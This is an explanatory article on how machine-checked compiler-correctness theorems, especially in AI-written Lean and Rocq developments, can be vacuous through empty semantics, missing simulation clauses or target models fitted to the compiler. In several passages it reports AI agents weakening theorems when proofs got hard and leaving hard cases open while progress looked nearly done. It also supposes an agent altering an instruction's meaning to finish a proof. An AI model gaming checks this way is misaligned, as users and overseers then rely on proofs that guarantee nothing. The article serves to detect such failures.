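# Vacuous compiler-correctness proofs in AI-written developments

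## What does a compiler-correctness theorem claim, and what does the proof checker check?

A compiler translates a program written in a language such as C into a language that a machine runs. A verified compiler comes with a computer-checked mathematical proof that the translation keeps the program's meaning. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler whose proof is written in Rocq (formerly Coq). Rocq and Lean are proof assistants. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in a proof assistant, which checks every step of the proofs.

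A compiler-correctness theorem can be vacuous, meaning it is true only because nothing meets its hypotheses or because its conclusion requires nothing. A proof assistant accepts a vacuous theorem just as it accepts a useful one, and a compiler that discards every program may satisfy it. Human authors can make this mistake too, but someone who works with a definition for months has a fair chance of noticing that no program runs under it. When an AI system writes the language definitions, compiler, theorem and proof, there may be no person who has read any of them, and the checker's approval is then the user's only evidence that the compiler is correct.

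### The four parts, on a small language

A verified compiler has four parts: a source semantics, a target semantics, the compiler and the proof. A semantics formally defines what every program in a language does when it runs. The compiler is a function that takes a source program and returns either a target program or an error. The proof relates the compiler to the two semantics. Patterson and Ahmed (2019), in *The Next 700 Compiler Correctness Theorems*, trace this arrangement to a 1973 paper by F. Lockwood Morris. He drew it as a square in which the source and target programs each have a meaning, and the target program's meaning must correspond to the source program's. Patterson and Ahmed consider Morris's theorem essentially the same as the one CompCert's developers proved more than thirty years later.

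A very small language is enough to show everything that can go wrong. It has expressions `e` and commands `c`:

```
e ::= n | x | e - e | e / e
c ::= x := e | print e | c ; c | while e do c
```

Integers have no upper limit, and variables start at 0. Division drops the remainder, and division by 0 has no value. The loop `while e do c` repeats `c` as long as `e` is not 0.

The source semantics describes a run as a series of steps between states. A state consists of the commands still to run and the current values of the variables. Each step deals with the command at the front. An assignment changes a variable, a print outputs a number, and a sequence splits into its two commands. A loop whose test is 0 disappears; otherwise it puts a copy of its body in front of itself. A program with no commands left has finished. If the front command divides by 0, no rule applies, and the state has no next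 step. Here is a program that prints 2, 3 and 6 and then finishes:

```
x := 3; while x do (print 6 / x; x := x - 1)
```

The target language belongs to a stack machine, which keeps its intermediate results on a stack. The machine's state is the position of the next instruction, the stack and the values of the variables. A correct compiler turns the program above into this:

```
0  push 3       5  load x      10  sub
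1  store x      6  div         11  store x
2  load x       7  print       12  jump 2
3  jumpz 13     8  load x      13  halt
4  push 6       9  push 1
```

`sub` and `div` each take two numbers off the stack and put the result back. `store` and `print` each take one number off. `jumpz 13` also takes one number off, and jumps to instruction 13 if that number is 0. A machine state whose next instruction is `halt` is final. A state has no next step if its next instruction is a `div` by 0 or a `sub` with fewer than two numbers on the stack.

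### Behaviours and going wrong

The source program takes fewer steps than the machine, and the machine has a stack that the source lacks, so nobody can require the two runs to be identical. What has to match is the behaviour: what an observer can see of a run. CompCert's *Whole-program behaviors* distinguishes four kinds. A program may terminate after a finite series of outputs. It may run forever and at some point fall silent, or run forever and keep producing output. Or it may go wrong, which means that it reaches a state from which the semantics gives no next step although the program has not finished. (In CompCert the outputs are records of calls to the outside world, and a terminating behaviour includes an exit code. The small language has only printed numbers.)

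Swapping the two commands in the loop body above gives a program that goes wrong. It lowers `x` first, so it prints 3 and 6 and then tries to compute 6 / 0. Going wrong corresponds to undefined behaviour in C.

`S ⇓ B` means that program S has behaviour B. A program can have several behaviours. For example, C does not specify the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, so a compiler may choose any order.

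### Forward and backward statements

That freedom is the reason why Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, considers it too strict to require that a source program S and its compiled program C have exactly the same behaviours. Two weaker requirements remain, one for each direction:

```
forward:    for every B,  S ⇓ B  implies  C ⇓ B
backward:   for every B,  C ⇓ B  implies  S ⇓ B
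```

The forward statement is usually easier to prove, because the proof can follow the source program's run step by step, but it guarantees the user less. For the countdown program, a compiled program that sometimes prints 2, 3, 6 and sometimes prints 99 satisfies the forward statement, because the correct output is one of its possible behaviours, but it violates the backward statement, because the source program never prints 99.

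If the target language is deterministic, so that every target program has only one behaviour, the forward statement implies the backward one. Suppose the compiled program C has behaviour B, and let B′ be a behaviour of the source program S. By the forward statement, C also has B′. Since C has only one behaviour, B and B′ are the same, so S has B, as the backward statement requires. This argument assumes that S has at least one behaviour.

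Both statements need an exemption for programs that go wrong. Take a program that assigns 1 / 0 to a variable and never reads the variable. An optimising compiler should be able to delete the assignment, but the compiled program then runs to the end where the source program gets stuck. Leroy therefore restricts the forward statement to behaviours other than going wrong, and the backward statement to safe source programs, meaning those that cannot go wrong.

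### CompCert's theorem

Putting these pieces together gives the theorem that CompCert's *Module Complements* states under the name `transf_c_program_is_refinement`. With `Comp` for the compiler, it reads:

```
for all S and C:
  if    Comp(S) = OK(C)
  and   no behaviour B with S ⇓ B is going wrong
  then  for every B,  C ⇓ B  implies  S ⇓ B
```

The theorem means that if compilation succeeds and the source program cannot go wrong, then every behaviour of the compiled program is a behaviour of the source program.

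This is a corollary of a slightly stronger result that also covers unsafe programs. Under the stronger result, each behaviour of the compiled program must either equal a source behaviour or improve on one. It improves on a source behaviour that goes wrong if it starts with the same outputs that the source produced before going wrong. After those outputs, the compiled program may do anything. For the swapped countdown, the compiled program must print 3 and 6 first.

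People who verify their source code need the backward form. Suppose someone has proved that all behaviours of a source program lie in a set of acceptable behaviours, which excludes going wrong. Every behaviour of the compiled program is also a behaviour of the source program, so it lies in that set too. This holds for every such set, so nobody has to redo the compiler proof for each application.

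### How a simulation proves it

A run can be endless and there are infinitely many programs, so the proof cannot go through runs one at a time. The standard method is a simulation relation, which is a relation between source states and target states that holds at the start and survives every step. It has three clauses:

- Initial states: every state in which the source program can start has a related state in which the compiled program can start.
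- Steps: if a source state and a target state are related and the source takes a step, the target can move, with the same output, to a state related to the new source state.
- Final states: if a source state and a target state are related and the source state is final, the target state is final too and gives the same result.

For the small language, a source state and a machine state are related when the variables have equal values, the stack is empty, and the machine is at the code for the commands still to run. The source assignment `x := x - 1` is one step, which the machine matches with instructions 8 to 11. Splitting a sequence into its two commands is also one source step, which the machine matches by doing nothing. A safeguard must prevent the machine from doing nothing forever while the source program keeps running, which matters for programs that never terminate. The initial clause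 relates the two starting states, the step clause preserves the relation and requires the same outputs on both sides, and the final clause ensures that the compiled program terminates when the source does.

Leroy describes a CompCert back-end that goes through six intermediate languages between its input language, Cminor, and PowerPC assembly. He proves a forward simulation for each pass, chains the passes, and proves separately that the assembly language is deterministic as long as the outside world is. Any simulation relation that meets all three clauses works. The relations do not appear in the theorem about behaviours, so a user of the compiler never has to look at them.

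### What the kernel checks

A proof assistant contains a kernel, a small program that checks each proof against its stated theorem. The kernel accepts a proof only if every inference is valid, and it applies the same check whether a person wrote the proof, a search procedure found it, or a language model produced it on the thousandth attempt. This is why a proof in Rocq or Lean deserves a good deal of trust as a proof of its stated theorem.

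The kernel cannot compare a semantics with the language it is supposed to define, because it has no access to the C standard or to a processor manual. If the target semantics defines `sub` as addition, the kernel will accept a proof about a machine whose `sub` adds. Patterson and Ahmed write that if people do not know, or cannot understand, what was proved, the proof itself is "perhaps, meaningless". They are content to leave proofs to experts, but they insist that the users of a verified compiler be able to understand its theorem.

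So a person still has to read the theorem's statement, whose hypotheses can be narrower than they look. CompCert's original theorem was correctly proved, but it covered only whole programs. Patterson and Ahmed point out that it therefore gave no guarantee for code linked with a separately compiled library, which is how people use C compilers nearly all the time. The theorem now also covers separately compiled files, provided that CompCert compiled all of them.

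A person also has to read the definitions that the statement depends on: `⇓` for both languages, what counts as going wrong, and what counts as an output. Much of the rest can be skipped. The 2009 development had about 37,600 lines, 44 percent of them proof scripts, which a reader can skip because the kernel has checked them. A reader can also skip the six intermediate languages, since a mistake in one of them might make the proof impossible but could not make the final theorem false. The semantics of Cminor and PowerPC assembly, which a reader does need, took 1,083 lines together, about 3 percent of the whole. The reader also needs the shared definitions of numbers and memory. The compiler appears in the statement too, but the reader only needs to know that it is the same compiler that will be run, because the theorem holds whatever is inside it.

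A proof can also depend on axioms, which are propositions that the kernel accepts without proof. Leroy lists three: function extensionality (two functions are equal if they agree on every argument), proof irrelevance (any two proofs of one proposition are equal), and the law of excluded middle. All three are standard and consistent with the logic he used. But the kernel would also accept an axiom asserting that the compiler is correct, and the correctness proof would then take one line. A gap in a proof, marked "sorry" in Lean and "Admitted" in Rocq, has the same effect as an axiom. Both systems can list the axioms and gaps that a given theorem depends on.

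Even in careful work, the definitions are worth reading closely, because a theorem's meaning can depend on details that its own few lines don't show. In the 2009 article, a program that loops silently counts as running forever with every possible series of outputs, because no finite observation can refute any of them. With that definition alone, the forward statement would accept a silent loop as a correct translation of `while 1 do print 1`. Leroy noticed this and recovered determinism by considering only the shortest series of outputs for each endless run. CompCert's current definitions avoid the problem by distinguishing silent endless runs from productive ones.

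### Three wrong compilers

Most people cannot tell at a glance whether a correctness statement in Rocq or Lean is strong enough. A crude but surprisingly effective test is to replace `Comp` in the statement with an obviously useless compiler and check whether the statement is still true. Three such compilers are enough for the small language.

The halting compiler turns every program into the single instruction `halt`, so the compiled program stops at once and prints nothing. The looping compiler turns every program into `0 jump 0`, which runs silently forever. The rejecting compiler returns an error for every program.

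If any of these three compilers satisfies a theorem, that theorem alone cannot be a reason to trust a compiler. A theorem that excludes all three may still be too weak. For example, if it covers only programs without division, it can admit a compiler that translates every `/` as a subtraction.

Under this test, CompCert's form of the theorem excludes both the halting compiler and the looping compiler. The theorem covers all source programs, so one counterexample is enough for each, and `print 1` works for both. The halting compiler compiles `print 1` successfully, and the source program is safe because its only behaviour is to print 1 and terminate. The theorem therefore requires the compiled program to behave in the same way. But the compiled program terminates without printing anything, so the theorem is false of the halting compiler and cannot be proved for it. The looping compiler fails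 because its compiled program runs forever without printing anything, which is not a behaviour of `print 1` either.

The choice of program matters. The halting compiler translates `x := 1` correctly, since that program also terminates and prints nothing, and the looping compiler translates `while 1 do x := 1` correctly. A theorem whose hypotheses admitted only programs like these would exclude neither compiler. The swapped countdown would not expose either compiler under the original theorem, which exempts programs that go wrong. The stronger version with "improves" does rule out the halting compiler on that program, because the compiled code never prints 3 and 6.

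The argument also requires the target semantics to give `halt` and `jump 0` some behaviour. If it gave them none, there would be no B with `C ⇓ B`, and the backward statement would hold vacuously for both compilers. CompCert rules this out with a separate theorem that every program has at least one behaviour, whatever the language.

A compiler that rejects every program satisfies the theorem. The theorem's first hypothesis is that `Comp(S) = OK(C)`, which is never true of a compiler that always returns an error, so the theorem holds vacuously. Leroy acknowledges that such a compiler is "indeed verified, although useless". He treats which programs a compiler accepts as a question of quality, to be settled by testing. That is reasonable for CompCert, because anyone can run it on a C file and quickly see whether it produces code. When nobody has run the compiler, that evidence is missing, and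 the remedy is a further theorem about which programs the compiler must accept.

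## What if no source program runs, or the theorem ignores what programs do?

CompCert's theorem excludes the halting compiler only because programs like `print 1` run under the source semantics. If no program runs under the source semantics, the compiler has no behaviour to preserve and the theorem excludes no compiler. This happened in a verified JavaScript compiler that Basis, an AI research organisation, had agents write in March 2026. The development turned out to contain a behaviour relation that never held.

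### A source language in which nothing runs

The mistake is easy to make on the small language. Suppose an agent writes the step rules before the function that evaluates expressions, and leaves a placeholder for the function:

```
def eval (vars : Vars) (e : Expr) : Option Int := none   -- to do
```

`none` means that an expression has no value, which is correct for 1 / 0. The rules for assignments, prints and loops all require their expression to have a value, so these rules never apply. A sequence can still split into its two commands, but the run stops at the first assignment, print or loop. Every program contains at least one of these, so every program goes wrong before it has done anything. Each step rule is still correct, and the file compiles.

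Going wrong is now the only behaviour any source program has, so the forward statement, with its usual exemption for going wrong, has no instances. CompCert's backward statement has none either, because it covers only source programs that cannot go wrong. All three wrong compilers therefore satisfy both statements. The stronger CompCert theorem doesn't rule them out either, since it requires the compiled program to reproduce only what the source printed before going wrong, and the source printed nothing.

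Without the guard, the backward statement becomes false. A correct compiler turns the countdown into code that prints 2, 3 and 6 and terminates, which is no longer a behaviour of the source program. To satisfy the statement, a compiler would have to produce code that crashes at once, for example a lone `sub` on an empty stack. A false statement is much better for the author of the proof than a vacuous one, because the proof attempt fails and somebody has to find out why.

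A semantics can be emptier still. Here is a relation meant to define which outputs a terminating program prints:

```
inductive Terminates : State → List Int → Prop
  | step : Step s out s' → Terminates s' rest → Terminates s (out ++ rest)
```

The definition has one rule: if state `s` steps to `s'` and prints `out`, and `s'` terminates after printing `rest`, then `s` terminates after printing both. That rule is correct, but a second is missing, that a finished program terminates with no further output. Without it, proving that one state terminates always requires a proof that another does, so the relation is uninhabited. Lean still accepts the definition, because defining an uninhabited relation is legal.

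If `⇓` consists only of this relation, no program has any behaviour, not even going wrong. This changes the result for the guarded backward statement, because its guard, "no behaviour of S is going wrong", now holds for every program, and the statement requires the compiled program to have no behaviour either. In the table, "false" means false for every compiler that produces working code.

| Statement | Every program goes wrong at once | No program has any behaviour |
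|---|---|---|
| Forward, exempting going wrong | vacuous | vacuous |
| Backward, for safe source programs | vacuous | false |
| Backward, for all source programs | false | false |

The forward statement is therefore the most vulnerable to this problem, and people usually prove it first. A vacuous theorem can be detected from its proof, because the proof doesn't depend on the conclusion. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), on translating mathematics into Lean with AI agents, describes a check that replaces the conclusion with a meaningless one and tests whether the proof still compiles.

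### The Basis experiment

Basis wanted AI agents to write a compiler from JavaScript to WebAssembly, a low-level code format that web browsers run, along with the semantics and the proofs, all in Lean. One agent worked on it over a weekend in March 2026, and then four agents worked for 14 days. The development had 93,516 lines, with 14 proof holes and 17 axioms.

The behaviour relation was uninhabited, so any theorem that assumed a program behaved in some way under it was vacuously true. Counting proof holes would not have revealed the problem, because a vacuous theorem can have a complete proof. Trying to prove that one particular program has one particular behaviour exposes such a relation.

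Basis later added a requirement to the agents' prompt that relations be inhabited. This is sensible and easy to add, but it is weak, since a single example satisfies it. A semantics of the small language in which only assignments of constants run easily meets it. Every program that runs under that semantics terminates and prints nothing, so the halting compiler translates all of them correctly. A more useful requirement would name the examples that the file must prove, such as that the countdown prints 2, 3, 6 and terminates.

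The usual signs of progress on the project's own status page had little to do with this problem. *VerifiedJS Agent Dashboard* (2026), in a copy from the evening of 19 March, lists four agents called `jsspec`, `wasmspec`, `proof` and `supervisor`, and counts 12 proof holes. It also has a table with a row for each language in the compiler's chain and a column for its semantics. In that column, the step function and the behaviour relation `Behaves` are ticked for WebAssembly and for one of the intermediate languages. A tick means that somebody has written the definition, and the table has no column for whether any program satisfies it.

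The proof column of the same table reads "stub" for nearly every pass. Only the optimiser has a tick for its proof, and at that point it returned its input unchanged. Simple arithmetic programs compiled and ran on wasmtime, a separate WebAssembly engine, but a number such as 1.5 came out as 0. That bug would have made the correctness theorem impossible to prove if the semantics on both sides had been faithful, but the forward theorem would still have been provable with an uninhabited source semantics.

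The number of proof holes rose from 12 to 14 over the experiment, but that change alone means almost nothing, because agents create more holes when they state more theorems and can remove holes by weakening a theorem.

Basis also ran into step functions declared with `partial def`. Lean normally requires a proof that a recursive function terminates, because unrestricted recursion could make its logic inconsistent. `partial def` removes that requirement. Lean still compiles and runs the function, but the kernel gets only its name and type, so proofs can't use its definition. If `eval` in the small language were declared this way, an interpreter built on it would still print 2, 3 and 6 for the countdown, but nobody could prove that 6 / 3 evaluates to 2.

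With an opaque semantics, unlike an empty one, Lean can prove neither that `print 1` runs nor that it doesn't. The function's definition is unavailable to the kernel, so any theorem proved about it without extra axioms holds for every function of the same type, including the placeholder that always returns `none`. Such a theorem can't depend on anything specific to JavaScript. Tests don't reveal the problem, because the interpreter works. A repair is usually possible because a single step only has to look through a finite piece of program and so always terminates, though Lean may need some help to prove this.

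The agents also proved 40-odd easy cases and left open the hard ones, where a compiler is most likely to be wrong. The number of finished cases measures effort, but because a proof about a language goes construct by construct, a long list of them makes the theorem look nearly done. In the small language, this would be like proving the cases for assignments, prints and sequences and leaving a "sorry" for loops. A compiler that translates every loop into nothing would pass all the finished cases.

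### Valid programs that get stuck

An empty semantics is easy to detect once somebody looks, because nothing runs, but the problem is harder to notice when most programs run and only a few valid ones get stuck. Suppose the small language's rule for division requires both numbers to be positive. The countdown still runs as before. But `print (0 - 7) / 2`, which should print -3, now has no next step, so it counts as going wrong and CompCert's form of the theorem doesn't cover it. If an optimiser computed constant divisions in advance and rounded down, as Python does, the compiled program would print -4. The theorem would still hold, as it would for any other output.

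A semantics doesn't distinguish a program that is stuck because the language forbids it from one that is stuck because somebody forgot a rule. Campbell (2012), in *An Executable Semantics for CompCert C*, raised this worry about CompCert. Its semantics of C represents undefined behaviour only by the absence of a rule, so if the rule for a legitimate program is missing, the compiler is allowed to translate that program into anything.

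He tested it by making the semantics executable. CompCert defined the steps of a C program as relations, which are convenient for proofs but don't give a way to compute the next step. Campbell wrote an interpreter, a set of functions that compute it, and proved in Rocq that the functions take only steps that CompCert's semantics allows, and that they can take all of those steps except calls to some external functions. C leaves the evaluation order open, so the functions also take a strategy as input, which picks the part of an expression to evaluate next. Because of the proofs, if a program got stuck in the interpreter for lack of a rule, the rule was missing from CompCert's definitions and not just from Campbell's functions.

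He began with a program of a few lines that stores a function's address in a variable and calls the function through it. The program got stuck because the semantics required the called expression to have a function type, while the variable had the type "pointer to function". The compiler contained the correct check and translated such programs properly, but its proof gave no guarantee for these calls. The gap dated from version 1.7, when CompCert's parser stopped inserting a conversion that had hidden the mistake in the semantics. Fixing it also shortened the proofs.

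The next tests used Csmith, a generator of random C programs that other researchers had already used to find bugs in CompCert. The hand-written support code that accompanies every Csmith program revealed an error in the semantics, though the random code revealed none. The support code contains an expression of the form `test ? a : b` in which one branch is an 8-bit integer and the other a 32-bit one. The C standard requires a conversion to a common type, but CompCert's rule required the chosen branch to already have the type of the whole expression. When the 8-bit branch was chosen, the program therefore had no next step.

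The compiled program worked anyway, since CompCert handles all these integers as 32-bit words. But the failure led Campbell to write a function whose branches were an integer and a floating-point number. The compiler failed on that function too, because it had the same omission as the semantics. A later pass detected the mismatch and stopped with an error, so CompCert did not produce bad code. According to Campbell, correcting the semantics would have left the main theorem true, because the compiler is always allowed to reject a program, but it would have made some of the intermediate theorems about the front end false.

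This bug is most relevant to AI-written compilers. The proof checks the compiler against the semantics, so it can't reveal a gap that both share. Careful people developed CompCert's semantics and compiler over years. I expect shared omissions to be more common when one model writes both in the same week, from the same idea of the language, although nobody seems to have measured this.

The GCC project's "torture" tests, which cover unusual uses of C, also revealed some minor gaps in the semantics. It lacked a few rules for type conversions and did not set global variables to zero at the start, though the compiler did both correctly. The tests also exposed deliberate limits. The C standard allows a program to compare pointers when one points just past the end of an object, but CompCert left this undefined. Campbell could find no mention of this limit in the documentation and wrote that he would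 never have known about it without testing.

Sometimes a program gets stuck because of a bug in the program rather than in the semantics. Cuoq (2011), in *CompCert gets a safe interpreter mode*, recalls a memory-copying function advertised as portable that began by moving a pointer back by one, which is undefined if the pointer was at the start of its block. Someone has to check each case against the language standard to decide whether the program or the semantics is wrong. Cuoq was writing about CompCert's interpreter, which is built on the compiler's own reference semantics. Leroy added it in response to Campbell's work, and it can explore every evaluation order that C allows.

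Ellison and Rosu (2012), in *An Executable Formal Semantics of C with Applications*, report that their semantics, executable from the beginning, handles 99.2 percent of 776 GCC torture tests correctly. Campbell reused their project's selection of tests.

Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* presents an AI-written semantics of Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. No human wrote or read any of the code in this 2026 project. Paradigm says it expects the semantics to differ from real Solidity in many undetected ways, and it runs a public competition to find the differences. This is a good time to look for them because the part of the compiler that would rely on the semantics does not exist yet.

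### Theorems that compare too little

A source semantics can run every program and still leave the theorem no outputs to compare. Suppose the small language's step relation doesn't record outputs, so `print 6 / x` only checks that 6 / x has a value and moves on, and the machine's semantics omits outputs too. Programs still terminate, run forever or go wrong, so CompCert's form of the theorem still excludes two of the wrong compilers. The halting compiler fails on `while 1 do x := 1`, and the looping compiler fails on `print 1`.

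But the theorem compares only whether programs terminate, so a compiler that deletes every `print` and is otherwise correct satisfies it. The compiled countdown runs from 3 to 0 without printing anything, then terminates. A compiler that replaced each printed number with 99 would also satisfy the theorem. For languages whose programs produce output, the test with three useless compilers therefore needs a fourth that gets the output wrong. If the theorem covers only terminating programs, as many first attempts do, the halting compiler passes as well.

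The comparison itself can also be too weak. When source and target have different kinds of values, a theorem can't ask for equal results and uses a relation between them:

```
for every B,  S ⇓ B  implies  there is a B′ with  C ⇓ B′  and  B ≈ B′
```

The theorem's strength depends on `≈`. If `≈` is defined as `True`, it holds for any two arguments, and the theorem requires only that the compiled program have some behaviour. The halting compiler and the looping compiler both satisfy this requirement.

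A mild and defensible version of this appears in an AI-written proof. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) reports using Claude Code to prove the correctness of one pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for the programming language inside Rocq. The proof took about 96 hours and 7,800 lines. Its whole-program result compares the values that the source and target programs return. Two pieces of data match if they have the same constructor and their parts match. Two functions always match, because the definition for that case is `True`.

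The definition is this weak because an observer can read a number off the screen but can't look inside a function, and because it follows an earlier proof by human experts. But if a source program returns a list of functions, the compiled program need only return a list of the same length with functions in it, and those functions could do anything. The main theorem behind this result uses a stricter relation, under which two functions match only if they give matching results for matching arguments. Someone who reads only the final corollary would therefore underrate what Paraskevopoulou's proof establishes. If a development had only the weak relation, someone who read the corollary without checking the definition would overrate the proof.

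In the extreme case, a theorem's entire statement is `True`. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents translated CompCert from Rocq to Lean. The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements first and left most of the proofs for later. Everything built, but the first audit against the Rocq original found that 1,091 theorem statements had become `True`. The agents restored them before the main proof work began.

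In the same project, one theorem about floating-point numbers became too strong rather than empty. It lost two of its assumptions in translation because Lean silently dropped assumptions that the statement did not mention by name. Eleven broad rounds of review missed the error. The agents found it while working on the proof, because the theorem was now false, and they produced a counterexample that the kernel checked. Proof work tends to expose statements that are too strong, but not those that are too weak. The 1,091 empty statements came to light because there was an original to compare them with, which a compiler that an AI writes from scratch does not have.

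### Simulations with a clause missing

In CompCert, a bad simulation relation can only make the proof fail. Some projects stop at the simulation and present it as the correctness theorem. The theorem is then that some relation satisfies the simulation's clauses, and if a clause is missing, relations that nobody intended can satisfy the rest. The examples below are constructed, not taken from published AI projects.

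If the initial clause is left out, the empty relation, which relates no states, satisfies the clauses for steps and final states whatever the compiler does, because both begin "if a source state and a target state are related". A proof can end up with this relation by accident if its definition includes one condition too many. For the small language, the relation should require the machine's stack to be empty. If it also requires the top of the stack to hold the value of the last expression, no machine state can meet both conditions, even though each sounds reasonable. The initial clause exposes the mistake because it requires a related machine state for the start of every program.

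If the initial clause is restored and the final one left out, the relation that relates every source state to every machine state satisfies the initial clause. The step clause requires the machine to produce the same output as each source step, but if the source step prints nothing, the machine may stutter, meaning it takes no step. So if no step produces output and nothing limits how often the machine may stutter, the always-true relation works for any compiler. It fails when programs produce output, because on `print 1` the machine has to print 1, and the halting compiler's code can't. But in a semantics that records no output, every step is silent, so if the final clause is also missing, any compiler passes.

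The usual limit on stuttering excludes the halting compiler but not the looping compiler. It attaches a natural number to each source state and requires the number to fall whenever the source takes a step and the machine does not. The halting compiler fails this requirement on `while 1 do x := 1`, which keeps returning to the same states, so the number cannot keep falling. The looping compiler meets the requirement if every source state is related to the machine at instruction 0. The machine then executes `jump 0` for each silent source step, so the number never has to fall, and without a final clause the proof doesn't have to show that the machine ever finishes.

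The final clause excludes the looping compiler but cannot replace the limit on stuttering. Suppose the semantics has no outputs, and every source state is related to the halting compiler's machine at instruction 0, where the next instruction is `halt`. All three clauses then hold even though the compiler discards every program, because the machine's start is related to every program's start, each source step is matched by zero machine steps, and the machine is already in a final state when the source finishes.

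The theorem statement itself rarely shows these conditions. The end-to-end theorem of Wang and colleagues concludes with a single term, `BackwardSim`, applied to the source and target programs, so how much it proves depends on how that term is defined. Their extensive tests compare the Lean compiler's output with CompCert's and, as they point out, do not check the semantics or the statements. In the Basis project, the passes had separate correctness files, and joining them into one end-to-end theorem was still an open item on the March task list. Until they are joined, someone has to read each file's relation separately, because no later proof depends on that relation having the right clauses.

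## What if the target semantics was written to fit the compiler's output?

The theorem is about the compiled program as it runs under the target semantics, even if the source semantics runs every program and the theorem compares every output. If the target semantics differs from the real machine, a strong and correctly proved theorem can still be wrong about what users will see.

### The same mistake on both sides

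To compute `a - b`, a correct compiler for the small language pushes `a`, pushes `b` and emits `sub`. The real machine subtracts the number on top of the stack from the number below it. Suppose an agent writes a compiler that pushes `b` first, and then writes the machine model with the same idea of subtraction in mind. With the top of the stack on the left, the two rules are:

```
real machine:   t :: u :: rest   becomes   (u - t) :: rest
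model:          t :: u :: rest   becomes   (t - u) :: rest
```

The two mistakes cancel out. For `x := x - 1`, the compiled code pushes 1, then `x`, and the model computes `x - 1`. In the model, the compiled countdown prints 2, 3 and 6 and terminates, and the correctness proof succeeds with every clause of the simulation in place. On the real machine, the same code computes `1 - x`. There `x` alternates between 3 and -2, and the program prints 2, -3, 2, -3 forever.

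Nothing inside Lean reveals the problem. The theorem excludes the halting and looping compilers, as it should, and running the compiled countdown in the model gives the expected output. But the theorem also excludes the correct compiler, because its code computes `1 - x` in this model. An agent that corrected only the compiler would see the proof break and might well restore the mistake.

In the extreme case, the theorem doesn't constrain the real machine at all. Suppose the model has an instruction `do c` for every source command `c`, defined to behave as the source semantics prescribes. The compiler then wraps the whole program in one such instruction, and the proof is nearly trivial. The printer, the unverified code that writes out the target program as text for the assembler, has to do all the actual compiling. If it writes `halt` for every `do c`, the user has the halting compiler with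 a valid proof. This example is hypothetical, but real compilers have milder instructions of the same kind.

### Leaving instructions out and changing what they do

Many machine models fit the compiler in a harmless sense, because they cover only the instructions that the compiler emits. A processor has far more instructions than any one compiler needs. The compiler can't emit an instruction that the target language lacks, so leaving it out doesn't weaken the theorem. When a later version of the compiler needs that instruction, somebody has to add a rule for it.

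An agent could finish a stuck proof by giving an instruction the wrong meaning in the target model. Suppose the model defines `sub` correctly but the compiler pushes its operands in the wrong order. The proof gets stuck on subtraction, with `b - a = a - b` left to prove. Swapping the two pushes in the compiler lets the proof go through, but so does swapping `t` and `u` in the model. If the agent's task is only to finish the proof, either edit will do. No published AI project seems to document an agent making the second edit, so for now this failure is known only from constructed examples. Both human and AI projects have produced target models that are wrong for other reasons.

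The finished model doesn't show which edit somebody made, since `t - u` looks as natural as `u - t`. A reviewer can determine whether a rule is right, whatever the reason for it, by comparing it with an independent reference, such as the processor manual or a formal model by other people. Running the same instructions on hardware also determines this, but only for the inputs tried. The edit history can show that a rule changed just when a stuck proof began to succeed, but genuine corrections look the same there, so the history is mainly useful for deciding which rules to check first.

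### The Axon compiler

Axon, a compiler from a small Fortran-inspired language to 64-bit Arm assembly, has the best-documented AI-written machine model. In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, Rinard (2026) describes Axon as the first verified compiler from a programming language to assembly that a coding agent developed entirely. Claude Code wrote all 38,188 lines in Lean in 34 days under Rinard's supervision. About 31,000 of those lines are theorems and their proofs.

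Axon's basic translation is fully verified. Its optimisations are not, but each one produces a certificate, a record of why the optimised program behaves as the original did. A verified checker examines the certificate, and Axon discards the optimisation if the check fails.

The agent wrote the first version of the source semantics from a single prompt on day 4, and the machine model and code generator on day 7. The source semantics now has about 200 lines and the machine model about 500. The model covers only the instructions the compiler uses, because modelling the whole Arm architecture would have greatly enlarged the project for little benefit. Rinard scanned both semantics and found them broadly plausible, but did not attempt a rigorous audit.

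So one agent wrote both the compiler and its target machine on the same day, which is how the subtraction error could arise. That is no evidence, however, that the agent wrote the machine's semantics to fit the compiler's output. Rinard reports that the agent sometimes weakened theorems when proofs became difficult, but his examples don't include changing an instruction's meaning.

He does report that Axon's model differs from the hardware on one instruction, fused multiply-add, which computes a × b + c in one step. The processor rounds only after the addition, whereas the model also rounds after the multiplication. On a machine with two significant decimal digits, 1.1 × 1.1 - 1.2 comes to 0.01 with one rounding but 0 with two, because 1.21 is first rounded to 1.2. A program that loops until the result is 0 could therefore stop in the model but keep running on the hardware.

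The proof depends on this inaccuracy. One of Axon's optimisations replaces a multiplication and an addition with the fused instruction, and the theorem requires the compiled program to halt with exactly the values that the source program computes. Axon's model makes the fused and unfused results equal by definition. In an accurate model they could differ, so nobody could prove that the checker is right to accept the replacement. Rinard states the mismatch openly, and it probably matters little for most programs, but readers could not guess it from the theorem.

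Loosening the source semantics would be a more faithful solution. C compilers may fuse the two operations even though this can slightly change the result, as Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) note in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. If Axon's source semantics allowed both results, the model could round once and the optimisation could still be proved correct.

Another problem was that Axon's register allocator used the register x18 for program data. macOS on Arm reserves x18, so a program can't rely on a value it keeps there. In the machine model, however, a register keeps its value until the program writes to it, so x18 was no different from any other register. A test program revealed the bug by giving a different result from its reference version. Axon now has a check that excludes x18 and two registers reserved for the linker.

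Rinard points out that a model of the hardware has no obvious place for such a convention, and that a correctness proof can easily leave it out. The model could include a rule that lets x18 take any value between two steps. The backward statement would then be false for a compiler that kept variables in x18.

### Testing Axon's model on a processor

In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) later compared the model with a real processor. The model was a relation, which Lean couldn't run, so the agent wrote an executable version and proved the two equivalent. A script generated random sequences of 6 to 32 instructions. It ran each sequence in the executable version, then printed and assembled it, ran it on an Apple M4 Pro, and compared the final states.

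In the first half hour, 82 percent of 8,200 random sequences exposed a defect, but a handful of faulty instructions is enough to cause mismatches in most random sequences. Five repairs removed all the mismatches, three in the printer, one in the model and one in both. A further 4,600 sequences produced no mismatches. Some of the printer's errors were harmless as long as the compiler used particular registers. For example, the printer always made register 0 the destination of certain bitwise operations, whichever register the instruction named.

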